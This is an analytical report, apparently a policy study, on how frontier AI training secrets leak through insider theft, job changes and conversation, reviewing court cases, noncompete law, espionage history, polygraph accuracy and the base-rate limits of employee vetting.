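In February 2026, prosecutors charged three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali, with taking chip secrets from Google and other companies. The chips were for phones rather than AI training. According to the indictment, the three sent files to outside accounts, and some of the material reached Iran. Google's security systems flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity in 2023, and the company cut off her access. Prosecutors say the defendants also photographed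 computer screens, which would leave no record of a download.

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted three former employees of TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker. Prosecutors said that one of them, Chen Li-ming, had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chip-making equipment. They said he then asked former colleagues still at TSMC for details of its most advanced manufacturing process, to help Tokyo Electron win more of TSMC's orders. TSMC noticed unusual access during routine monitoring.

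The closest match to a frontier AI researcher who takes training secrets to a rival is a civil case. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had helped train its Grok models. According to xAI's complaint, Li copied confidential files to a personal device after selling about $7 million of company shares, and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI said it discovered the copying in its security logs a few weeks later. A complaint gives only the company's side, and a civil claim needs less proof than a criminal charge.

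### What earlier checks might have found

Some details in the table come from guilty pleas or a verdict, and others are still allegations.

| Case | What the person took | Recipient | Citizenship or residence | How the employer found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted) | Files on chips and data-centre software | His own Chinese start-up; he also worked for another | Chinese; US permanent resident | Upload alert, after 18 months |
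| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged) | Recordings of meetings | None established | Saudi; US permanent resident | Staff found the recorder |
| Zhang, Apple (pleaded guilty) | Files and hardware | Planned job at a Chinese car company | Unclear | Suspicious resignation, then logs |
| Chen, Apple (charged) | Files and photographs | Allegedly sought a job at a Chinese car company | Unclear | A colleague saw him taking photographs |
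| Wang, Apple (charged) | Files, including source code | New employer with a Chinese parent | Unclear | Logs, after he had left |
| Levandowski, Google and Waymo (pleaded guilty) | Files | His own start-up, then Uber | American | Logs and a misdirected email |
| Ghandalis and Khosravi, Google and others (charged) | Files and photographs of screens | Unclear; some material allegedly reached Iran | Iranian nationals | Security alert at Google |
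| Chen Li-ming and others, TSMC (charged) | Data on a chip-making process | A Japanese supplier | Taiwanese | Routine monitoring |
| Li, xAI (civil suit) | Files | Allegedly for use at OpenAI | Unclear | Logs |

The next table lists judgements, made with hindsight, about whether a check could have revealed the problem earlier. "Possibly" means that a sign existed, though an investigator might not have understood it.

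| Case | Check at hiring | Continuous vetting | Access logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Unlikely: the known thefts began three years later | Probably: long stay in China, undisclosed executive jobs | Yes, but the software missed most of the copying |
| Alfozan | Possibly: public ties to a Riyadh investment firm, if they predate his hiring | Possibly: contact with Saudi officials, travel | Possibly: searches for executives' meeting rooms |
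| Zhang | Unlikely | Possibly: talks with a Chinese competitor | Yes |
| Chen | Unlikely | Possibly: job applications, travel | Partly: not the photographs |
| Wang | Unlikely | Possibly: a job accepted months earlier | Yes |
| Levandowski | Unlikely | Possibly: plans for his own company | Yes |
| Ghandalis and Khosravi | Unclear: ties to Iran prove no intent | Possibly: travel to Iran | Partly: not the photographs |
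| Chen Li-ming and others | Unlikely | Unlikely: contact between former colleagues is normal | Yes |
| Li | Unlikely | Possibly: a large share sale, a job at a rival | Yes |

A background check at hiring is a poor way to identify employees who will steal secrets. The public record does not show that anyone in these cases joined the company in order to steal. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first known upload, and the people who took files to a new job seem to have decided to do so when they were about to leave. A clean check from years earlier would have been very little help in predicting that decision.

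Of these cases, Alfozan's is the one in which a company could have learned the most from a hiring check. RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, lists him as a venture partner, and he joined it at around the same time as a Saudi prince. He said in a podcast that he wanted to build expertise in America before going home. A company could have read all of this without a government database, but it would still have had to decide what it meant. Many immigrants invest in their home country and hope to return there, and his employment record was excellent.

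Continuous vetting fits Ding's case best. Under the rules for clearance holders, or the SL5 draft's rules for sensitive posts, he would have had to report foreign contacts, outside work or both. He would probably have lied, but investigators can check a false report. He had already deceived his employer by having someone scan his badge in California while he was in China promoting his company, and comparing badge records with travel records would have exposed this.

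Someone has to be assigned to make such a comparison, because building security sees the badge records, the computer security team sees the uploads, and a manager knows about the leave. Large AI companies have begun to hire people for this work. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have advertised openly for counter-intelligence skills in the past couple of years, mostly at salaries of $200,000 to $500,000.

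Access logs did the most to reveal thefts, but often too late to prevent them. After employees resigned, Waymo and Apple used logs to reconstruct what those employees had taken. That helps a prosecutor or a civil court, and it may let the company recover files before a rival uses them, but the thief still knows what they have read. Logs would protect secrets better if software could stop an unusual download within minutes, but Ding's copying shows that a trivial change of format can defeat such software.

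Citizenship would have been a poor guide in these cases. Levandowski was American, the TSMC defendants were Taiwanese, and Ding and Alfozan had green cards, so the deemed-export rule did not cover them. An outright ban on foreign citizens would have excluded Ding and Alfozan, but also many colleagues who have not been accused of anything.

The threat of prison also looks weaker in practice than in the statute. Aschenbrenner expected government penalties to deter leaks. Zhang, Levandowski and Ding each faced up to ten years for a single count of theft. Zhang was sentenced to 120 days, Levandowski to 18 months, which a pardon cancelled, and Ding to just under a year. As Ding's lawyers argued, engineers may fear losing a career at a leading technology company more than they fear such sentences, though that loss would not deter someone who already has a well-paid job waiting abroad.

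### Why copied files fill the record

A theft appears in a table like the one above only if the employer notices and reports it, prosecutors choose to bring the case, and they have evidence that will persuade a jury. At each stage, some kinds of theft are more likely to drop out than others.

Companies may prefer to keep thefts quiet. Customers and investors learn from a prosecution that the company lost control of its secrets, and staff may have to testify about the technology the company wants to protect. A company can sue instead, as xAI did, or dismiss the person. Google reported Ding and testified against him, but nobody outside the industry knows how many other companies have settled similar problems in private.

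Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought the espionage case against Ding if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If investigators look harder at engineers with ties to China, they will find more thieves among them even if such engineers steal no more often than anyone else. Mint listed the Ding and Alfozan cases as background to Amy Kremer's warning about foreign nationals at AI companies. But nobody can tell how dangerous a nationality is from a list of prosecutions without knowing how many people of each nationality had similar access and how thoroughly anyone checked them.

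The bias towards copied files is probably stronger still. Every case in the table involves a file, a photograph, a recording or a piece of hardware, and none rests mainly on what someone remembered. The record would look much the same whether people passed on secrets from memory rarely or often.

In an invented example, employees deliberately leak 100 secrets, 20 by copying files and 80 by talking. If one in four file thefts is prosecuted, there would be five such cases. If only one in 200 spoken leaks is prosecuted, the expected number is 0.4, so most samples of this size would contain none. Someone who read only the court records would conclude that employees leaked secrets only by copying files, even though 80 of the 100 leaks were spoken.

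The cases also leave out thieves whom nobody caught. Ding used a cloud account run by the company he was stealing from, and Alfozan, if the charges are right, left a recorder in a room that security staff inspected. A professional working for an intelligence service would try to avoid such mistakes, and might learn a secret just by asking a researcher the right question over dinner. The checks that would have worked on the people in the table may therefore be much less effective against the opponents who most worry Aschenbrenner and the Harrises.

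## How training know-how moves through job changes and conversation

Researchers who leave one AI company for another usually take training know-how with them, and break no law by doing so. Others share some of what they know in conversation without changing jobs. Employment law partly determines how easily researchers can move, and California's strongly favours employees who want to leave.

### Noncompetes in California

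California has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements since 1872. California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. An AI company that buys a start-up may therefore be able to enforce a noncompete against the founders who sold it their shares, but not against the engineers it hires at the same time.

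In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held that section 16600 prohibits agreements that restrict a former employee's professional work, unless a statutory exception applies. Arthur Andersen had made the accountant Raymond Edwards sign such an agreement when it hired him as a tax manager in 1997, and it restricted his work for 18 months after he left, according to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*. The court also refused to allow "narrow restraints", which many employers had been using, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008) explains. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not bar a departing researcher from pretraining work at two named competitors, even for three months.

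The legislature wrote this reading into section 16600, effective January 2024, and added penalties. Including a noncompete in an employment contract is now unlawful, according to a guide from the vendor Vaquill (2026). Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a void noncompete is unenforceable wherever the employee signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue. It is uncertain how far this law reaches outside California. The law firm Fisher Phillips reviewed the first year of cases and found several competing interpretations, with no ruling yet from a California appeals court.

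### Inevitable disclosure

A company without a noncompete can still sue a former employee who takes its trade secrets or threatens to use them. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, it can ask a judge to keep her out of a new job, without proving that she did either, because the work would inevitably lead her to rely on what she knows.

The leading case in favour of the doctrine is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes online. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, the maker of Gatorade. PepsiCo argued that he knew its prices and its plans for 1995 and could not help using them. A district judge barred him from the new job through May 1995, and a federal appeals court upheld the order. According to Seyfarth's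 *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005), the court held that a company can prove its case by showing that the new job will inevitably make the employee rely on its secrets.

Redmond's conduct counted against him because he told colleagues he was only leaning towards Quaker's written offer when he had already accepted it. The appeals court also repeated its earlier view that taking a similar job with a competitor is not enough by itself to justify blocking the move. Even under this precedent, an AI researcher who was open about her plans would be harder to stop than Redmond.

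California's courts reached the opposite result in a case between two lock makers. Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at Schlage, accepted a job with its competitor Kwikset on 3 June 2000. Two days later he represented Schlage in confidential meetings with its largest customer, and he did not resign until 14 June. Whyte denied taking anything. When a court ordered him to return any secrets he had, he handed over a rubbish bag of shredded documents and a bag of destroyed disks.

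In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002), a California appeals court accepted that some of Schlage's information, such as its prices and costs, qualified as trade secrets. But it found too little evidence that Whyte had used these secrets or threatened to. The court rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure because it would impose a noncompete after the fact on someone who had never signed one.

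The judges also expected Schlage to describe each secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the trade, and they found "information about Schlage's new products" too broad. An AI company could describe a particular training method that precisely, but it would struggle to do the same for a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running.

Congress limited the inevitable disclosure doctrine in federal cases through the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A federal court acting under it cannot prevent someone from taking a job. The court can attach conditions to the job, but only on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". Its order also cannot conflict with a state law such as California's section 16600. But the act leaves state trade secret law in place, so a company can still invoke the doctrine in a state that accepts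 it. Dogan and Slater warn in *The Long Shadow of Inevitable Disclosure* (2023) that reformers focused on contracts have overlooked this threat to workers' mobility.

| Law | Can a company keep a researcher out of a competitor's job? |
|---|---|
| California | No, whether by contract or by inevitable disclosure |
| Illinois law, as applied to Redmond | Sometimes, if the job would make her rely on its secrets |
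| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No, but a court may set conditions if she threatens to misuse secrets |
| England | Yes, for a time, if she signed a reasonable noncompete |

### A failed national ban and paid waiting in Britain

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a nationwide ban on nearly all noncompetes, similar to California's rule. A federal judge in Texas set the ban aside that August, about two weeks before it was to take effect, and the FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025. Shoemaker (2025), in *How the FTC Ban on Noncompetes Will Impact Use of the Inevitable*, had argued that some courts might use the disclosure doctrine more if the ban survived, since many had rejected it, reasoning that employers could protect themselves by contract. Because the ban failed, employers can still use noncompetes wherever state law allows them.

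English courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI research arm, had imposed noncompetes of up to a year on some staff in Britain and paid them during that period. Google said it used such agreements selectively.

A researcher's knowledge of specific methods can go out of date within a year, though her judgement about how to run experiments would stay useful for much longer.

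But a noncompete that keeps a researcher from joining a company in San Francisco does nothing in itself for national security. It may also be hard to enforce in the case that matters most, because an English court order has little practical force over someone who has moved to Beijing.

### What the mobility studies measured

Economists and lawyers have studied noncompetes mainly to learn whether they slow innovation. Ronald Gilson, in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both had strong universities and many young electronics companies, but Silicon Valley pulled ahead. Gilson attributed much of this to California's section 16600, which let engineers take what they knew to a competitor or a start-up, whereas Massachusetts enforced noncompetes. Each employer lost something when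 engineers left, but the district as a whole gained. A comparison of two places cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of their other differences.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, used a monthly government survey of American households to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. In Silicon Valley the rate was about 40 per cent above the sample average. It was similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law played some part. But Californians outside the computer industry were covered by the same law and moved no more often than people elsewhere, so the law seems to permit job-hopping but not to be enough to cause it.

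The best evidence that noncompetes reduce job changes comes from Michigan, where the legislature made them enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute during antitrust reform. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare Michigan inventors, before and after the change, with inventors in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. Michigan inventors became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers, relative to the others. The drop was larger for specialists in narrow fields and people whose skills were tied to one firm.

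Researchers who know a frontier company's training methods are specialists of this kind, so a noncompete might affect them more than average. However, patent records miss anyone who moved and did not patent again. Marx, Singh and Fleming later found that enforcing noncompetes also encouraged inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce them. If the United States enforced noncompetes against its AI researchers, some might go abroad.

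These studies predate frontier AI, and they measure job changes rather than the transfer of secrets. They support Brundage's claim that know-how spreads when people can move freely, but they do not show how much of it reaches a hostile state.

### Moves between AI companies and to China

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks careers through public profiles. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one.

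A two-year retention rate of 80 per cent means that about 11 per cent of staff leave each year, and a rate of 67 per cent means that about 18 per cent do. At those rates, a group of 40 people who know one training method would lose between four and seven members a year. Not all of them would join a competitor, and people who hold the best secrets may be better paid and more inclined to stay. Still, if each person in the group had a 0.5 per cent chance of a hostile leak each year, the invented rate used earlier, the group would produce only about one leak in five years.

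Job changes can also carry know-how in both directions between two companies. Several senior people left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines Lab, which was announced in February 2025, and three of its founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Within a year, each company had employed people with recent experience of the other's work, and no one needed to copy a file for that to happen.

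Moves to China are rarer, at least among established researchers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later. A little over 2 per cent left each year on average, and some of those 13 may have gone to countries other than China or stopped doing research. Many of the 100 were academics, so the figure may not hold for staff at frontier companies.

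A few job changes may matter far more than the average one. Wu Yonghui, a Google vice-president who had worked on its AI models, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic AI research. In December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

Chinese companies have also done well with people who never worked in America. Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. The study relied on affiliations listed in publications, so it shows where people trained but not what colleagues told them.

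### Elicitation and careless talk

Someone who wants a training method may be able to learn it through conversation, without hiring the person who knows it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI research's culture of open discussion makes researchers receptive to technical questions. A stranger can ask such questions without seeming out of place at poster sessions and conference dinners, or online in technical forums and chat groups.

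An FBI brochure on elicitation describes "bracketing", in which the questioner offers a high and a low figure and waits for the expert to supply the right one. Another technique is to say something false and let the expert correct it. For example, a stranger at a conference might say that heavily filtering training data is a waste of effort. A researcher who replies that it made a big difference for her team has confirmed a result that may have taken her company months to establish.

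A researcher may have good reasons to talk to people at rival labs. Eric von Hippel, in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1987), interviewed staff at American steel minimills and found that engineers at nearly all of them traded know-how with competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another firm, who helped expecting a favour later. Most of this know-how was useful but not vital. AI researchers who compare notes with friends at other labs may be making similar trades, and a company that banned all such talk would lose the answers its own staff bring back.

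This custom works only if the person talking can tell useful details from vital ones, which is difficult in AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that researchers may not recognise which technical details are protected and which are publishable. A researcher's knowledge comes from published papers, common practice, rumours and her own experiments, and after a few years she may not remember where she learned a particular detail. A recipe can also consist entirely of public techniques, each harmless to mention, when the secret is that this particular combination works well.

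The same confusion can lead researchers to include sensitive details in drafts of conference talks, papers and grant applications, where nobody is trying to trick them.

Training employees would help if it told them exactly which details to keep to themselves. But that would require a list of the company's most valuable methods, written clearly enough for every employee to follow, and the list would itself be worth stealing. Vetting does not solve this either. An investigator can ask about a researcher's loyalty and truthfulness, but the researcher cannot report revealing something she didn't know was secret.

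### Know-how that only people carry

A conversation conveys only what the speaker can put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the know-how that this leaves out by following British and North American laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody had succeeded using written information alone. Every laboratory with a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Talking to someone who knew the theory but had no working laser was not enough. Details that had seemed too trivial to publish, such as the length of an electrical lead, could decide whether a laser worked.

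Collins describes a more extreme case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it in motion, and for about 20 years Western groups could not match their result. A group in Glasgow succeeded only after working alongside the Russians. Some of the Russians' expertise was what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. An experimenter does something in a certain way without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without noticing its value either. A company could obtain such knowledge by hiring the experimenter, but nobody could elicit it in casual conversation.

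For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who described a craft that newcomers took years to learn from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without successors, the skill could partly disappear even though the documents remained. The early Soviet and British bomb programs provide some support for this view. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their first bomb until 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to help build the American bomb, tested its own in 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and make plutonium, so tacit knowledge does not explain all of the delay.

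Know-how for training AI is in one way easier to steal than know-how for building lasers, because a thief can copy a program exactly, and a configuration file records hundreds of settings that a physicist might have left out of a paper. But more of the skill lies in deciding what to do when a large run goes wrong. *OPT* (2022), by Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta, reports at least 35 manual restarts during two months of training a large language model. Each time the training became unstable, the team had to choose an earlier point to restart from, and they often adjusted the settings. They also published their logbook, which shows that people can write down some of this experience.

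A spy who copies files may get a training recipe that works only until something unexpected happens. A spy who draws information out of a researcher in conversation may get only the central idea, which an experienced team could test quickly but a weak team might never get to work. A competitor gets the most complete version by hiring the researcher. This ranking is inferred from other fields, because nobody has published a comparable study of AI laboratories.

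### How fast rivals catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, took about four months to match the performance of the best closed ones. It also estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Know-how spread quickly in older industries too. Edwin Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms, *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), found that competitors generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. Mansfield's firms reported when competitors learned something, while Epoch measures when they matched a result. A rival can match a model with a different method or more computing power, or know the method for months before it has enough chips to use it.

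The measured lag also depends on the starting date. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The lag was 14 months if counted from November 2023, when Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which many people regard as a forerunner of o1. Lags between releases leave out the time a company spends using a method in private, when it is still secret and most worth stealing.

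Even a perfectly measured lag would not show how the rival caught up. Someone may have told the rival's researchers about the method or brought it with them to a job there. The researchers may also have discovered it independently or read about it in a published paper.

A developer can also learn from a competitor's finished model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are the companies' claims about their competitors. Distillation can also be legitimate, as when a developer uses one of its own models to train another.

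Outsiders can also learn parts of a model's design by using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's answers and response times may reveal something about its architecture, and that researchers have extracted one component of OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, through ordinary paid access.

An invented example shows why the cause matters so much. Suppose rivals can learn a method either from people who know it or by all other routes combined, and that each succeeds at random times but at a steady average rate. If the average lag is four months, the two together succeed an average of three times a year.

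| | Successes a year through people | Successes a year by other routes | Average lag now | Average lag if nobody talked or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are the main route | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 months | 24 months |
| Other routes dominate | 0.1 | 2.9 | 4 months | 4 months and 4 days |

Controlling what people do with their knowledge would be worth a great deal in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Someone who saw only the lag could not tell which case applied.

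Better evidence would come from training methods that leave no trace in the finished product. If a competitor adopted one soon after hiring somebody who knew it, and other competitors did not, the hire would be the likely explanation. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because companies keep their current methods secret. But a developer could record which of its unpublished methods later appeared in competitors' papers, and whether anyone who knew those methods had already moved to the competitor. No frontier company appears to have published such a record.

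## How well vetting finds people who will betray a trust

Vetting can do little to stop researchers from sharing know-how innocently, so its value depends largely on how often it finds people who would knowingly give a secret to someone hostile. The best evidence comes from governments, which have cleared millions of people and later caught some of them spying.

### Spies with security clearances

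*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who spied, tried to spy or committed closely related offences. Herbig wrote it from public sources for PERSEREC, a research centre on personnel security. The Pentagon founded the centre in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been spying for about 20 years.

Her figures show that 138 of the 209, about two-thirds, held a security clearance when they began, 95 of them at Top Secret level or above. Another 62 held none, and the status of nine is unknown. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and ten relied on their memory of classified information. Carrying secrets in memory also became more common, with four instances among people who began before 1980 and 15 among those who began in 1990 or later.

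Cleared people who spied had usually started spying after they passed the check. *Personnel Security*, part of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 review of government secrecy, says that few people take a government job intending to spy, though it gives no percentage. It names two exceptions, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who were already foreign agents when the government hired them.

Several more exceptions have come to light since then. Herbig describes how Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student, and how Velazquez then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. Both trained in Cuba in 1985. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years. Cuba also recruited Kendall Myers and then told him to look for work with access to secrets. He got a job at the State Department, which cleared him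 to Secret and later Top Secret. Myers often memorised information at work or took notes, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2009.

The commission could not have known about these three when it wrote that such cases were rare. Planted spies may still be a minority, but they are probably more common than the record suggests, because they have the most training in passing checks and some took decades to find.

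The record also cannot show what share of would-be spies vetting stops, because it lists the people vetting missed but leaves out those whom investigators turned away and those who never applied. Vetting could have stopped nine in ten would-be spies, or none, and still left a list of 209 names.

Known betrayal is rare. The CIA psychologist Ursula Wilder, in *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017), counts 20 people arrested for spying in 1984 and 1985, when arrests were unusually high, and compares them with the 1.2 million Top Secret clearances active in 2015. Ten arrests a year in a population of that size would be one for every 122,000 people. Vetting may be part of the reason, or few people may want to spy, or many spies may never be caught.

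### Why people spied

An investigator looks for motives such as debt, foreign ties and secrets that could be used for blackmail. Herbig recorded every motive she could find for each spy, and the table shows each motive as a percentage of all the motives recorded for that period.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% |
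| Disgruntlement | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Recognition or ego | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Money is the easiest motive to trace, but it has become less dominant. Even spies who wanted money often had no payments to trace. Of the 50 people in the latest group whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, often because the authorities caught them first. Credit records are also unlikely to reveal that someone feels passed over at work or has fallen in love.

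Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began before 1980. This is weak evidence against the Harrises' fear that China will threaten researchers' families, because the study covers only American citizens and many of the researchers who worry the Harrises are Chinese citizens.

Motives also change over time. According to Wilder, personality problems, an acute personal crisis and an easy opportunity usually come together before someone spies for selfish reasons. A crisis such as a divorce or a lost promotion can come long after hiring, and half of the people in Herbig's latest group were 40 or older when they began spying. Many troubled people go through the same crises and never betray anyone, so these signs are more useful to a manager who wants to help than to an investigator trying to identify a spy.

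### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

The closest precedent for vetting researchers who know algorithmic secrets is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that the FBI rigorously checked each person's background. Two physicists at its Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, still gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, each unaware that the other was doing so.

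Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the following year. British security officers had a report from the German authorities that he was a communist, but they gave it little weight, partly because it came from the Nazis. Britain needed physicists and put him to work on the bomb in 1941. He contacted Soviet intelligence the same year. When he moved to the American project in late 1943, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe, so Fuchs worked at Los Alamos without having had the rigorous check that AI Frontiers describes.

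Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard student when he arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. That October, on leave in New York, he looked for a Soviet contact and offered to help. He said much later that he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to.

A better check could have stopped Fuchs, because the damaging information was already on file. It probably could not have stopped Hall, who seems to have decided to pass secrets months after he was hired. Both men volunteered out of conviction, so neither fits the usual picture of a security risk. A researcher today who came to believe that no single country should control advanced AI would be just as hard to identify through financial checks.

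Los Alamos also censored mail and restricted travel, but staff could still go on leave or drive into Santa Fe, where Fuchs met his courier in 1945. Both men gave their contacts written notes and understood the work well enough to write much of it out themselves.

American codebreakers eventually exposed Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall by reading Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic bomb test. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing. The government never charged him, in part because it did not want to reveal in court that it could read the telegrams.

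### How accurate the polygraph is

Researchers have tried to measure the accuracy of one vetting tool, the polygraph. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner judges from these recordings whether the person is lying.

The fullest review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all testing whether people were lying about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. It concluded that polygraphs can detect such lies at rates well above chance but well below perfection. The committee expected polygraphs to be less accurate in screening, where examiners ask broad questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. It called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

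The committee imagined screening 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than it thought a real polygraph could be. An agency can make the test more or less sensitive.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting, few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |

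At the sensitive setting, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. At the strict setting it investigates only 41, but eight spies keep their jobs and have a passed test on their record. Changing the setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the agency needs a better test to reduce both.

Real spies may also prepare for the polygraph. The committee warned that people can deliberately alter every response the test measures, and that some methods of doing so seem to work in the laboratory. The Cubans gave Montes and Velazquez practice polygraphs during their training.

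The committee concluded that polygraphs are not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on them in screening employees. It said that an agency that uses them anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation. The Energy Department, whose nuclear laboratories the committee had in mind, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. An AI company could not copy even the smaller programme on its own, because a 1988 law bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors.

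### Three spies among 3,000 researchers

The same arithmetic applies to any check for something rare, whether it uses a polygraph, an interview or a credit report. Suppose AI companies employ 3,000 researchers with access to important secrets, three of whom are spies, and a check catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the check is much better than the polygraph in the table above, which wrongly flagged 16 per cent when it caught 80 per cent.

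On average the check flags 2.4 of the three spies and about 150 of the 2,997 loyal researchers. That makes about 152 people, of whom two or three are spies. If *b* is the share of researchers who are spies (the base rate), *s* the share of spies the check catches and *f* the share of loyal people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is a spy is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here, 1.6 per cent of the people flagged, or about one in 63, would be spies. For half of them to be spies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.08 per cent, or about one loyal researcher in 1,250.

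The result depends heavily on the base rate of spies, which nobody knows for AI companies. A rate of one in a thousand is not absurd for a laboratory that a hostile state badly wants to penetrate, since historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, which employed a few thousand people by the end of the war. If the Harrises' sources are right that China has penetrated every leading American AI company, the rate at those companies could be similar or higher. With 30 spies among the 3,000 researchers, about one flagged person in seven would be a spy. If the rate instead matched that of espionage arrests among people with Top Secret clearances, the 3,000 would probably include no spies, and the check would still flag 150 people.

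A flag would therefore be a bad reason to dismiss someone, but investigators could still use it to decide where to look. In the example, the flagged group makes up 5 per cent of the researchers and contains 80 per cent of the spies. Those who pass are about five times less likely to be spies than the average researcher before the check. But if the check catches each spy independently, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of the three spies passes.

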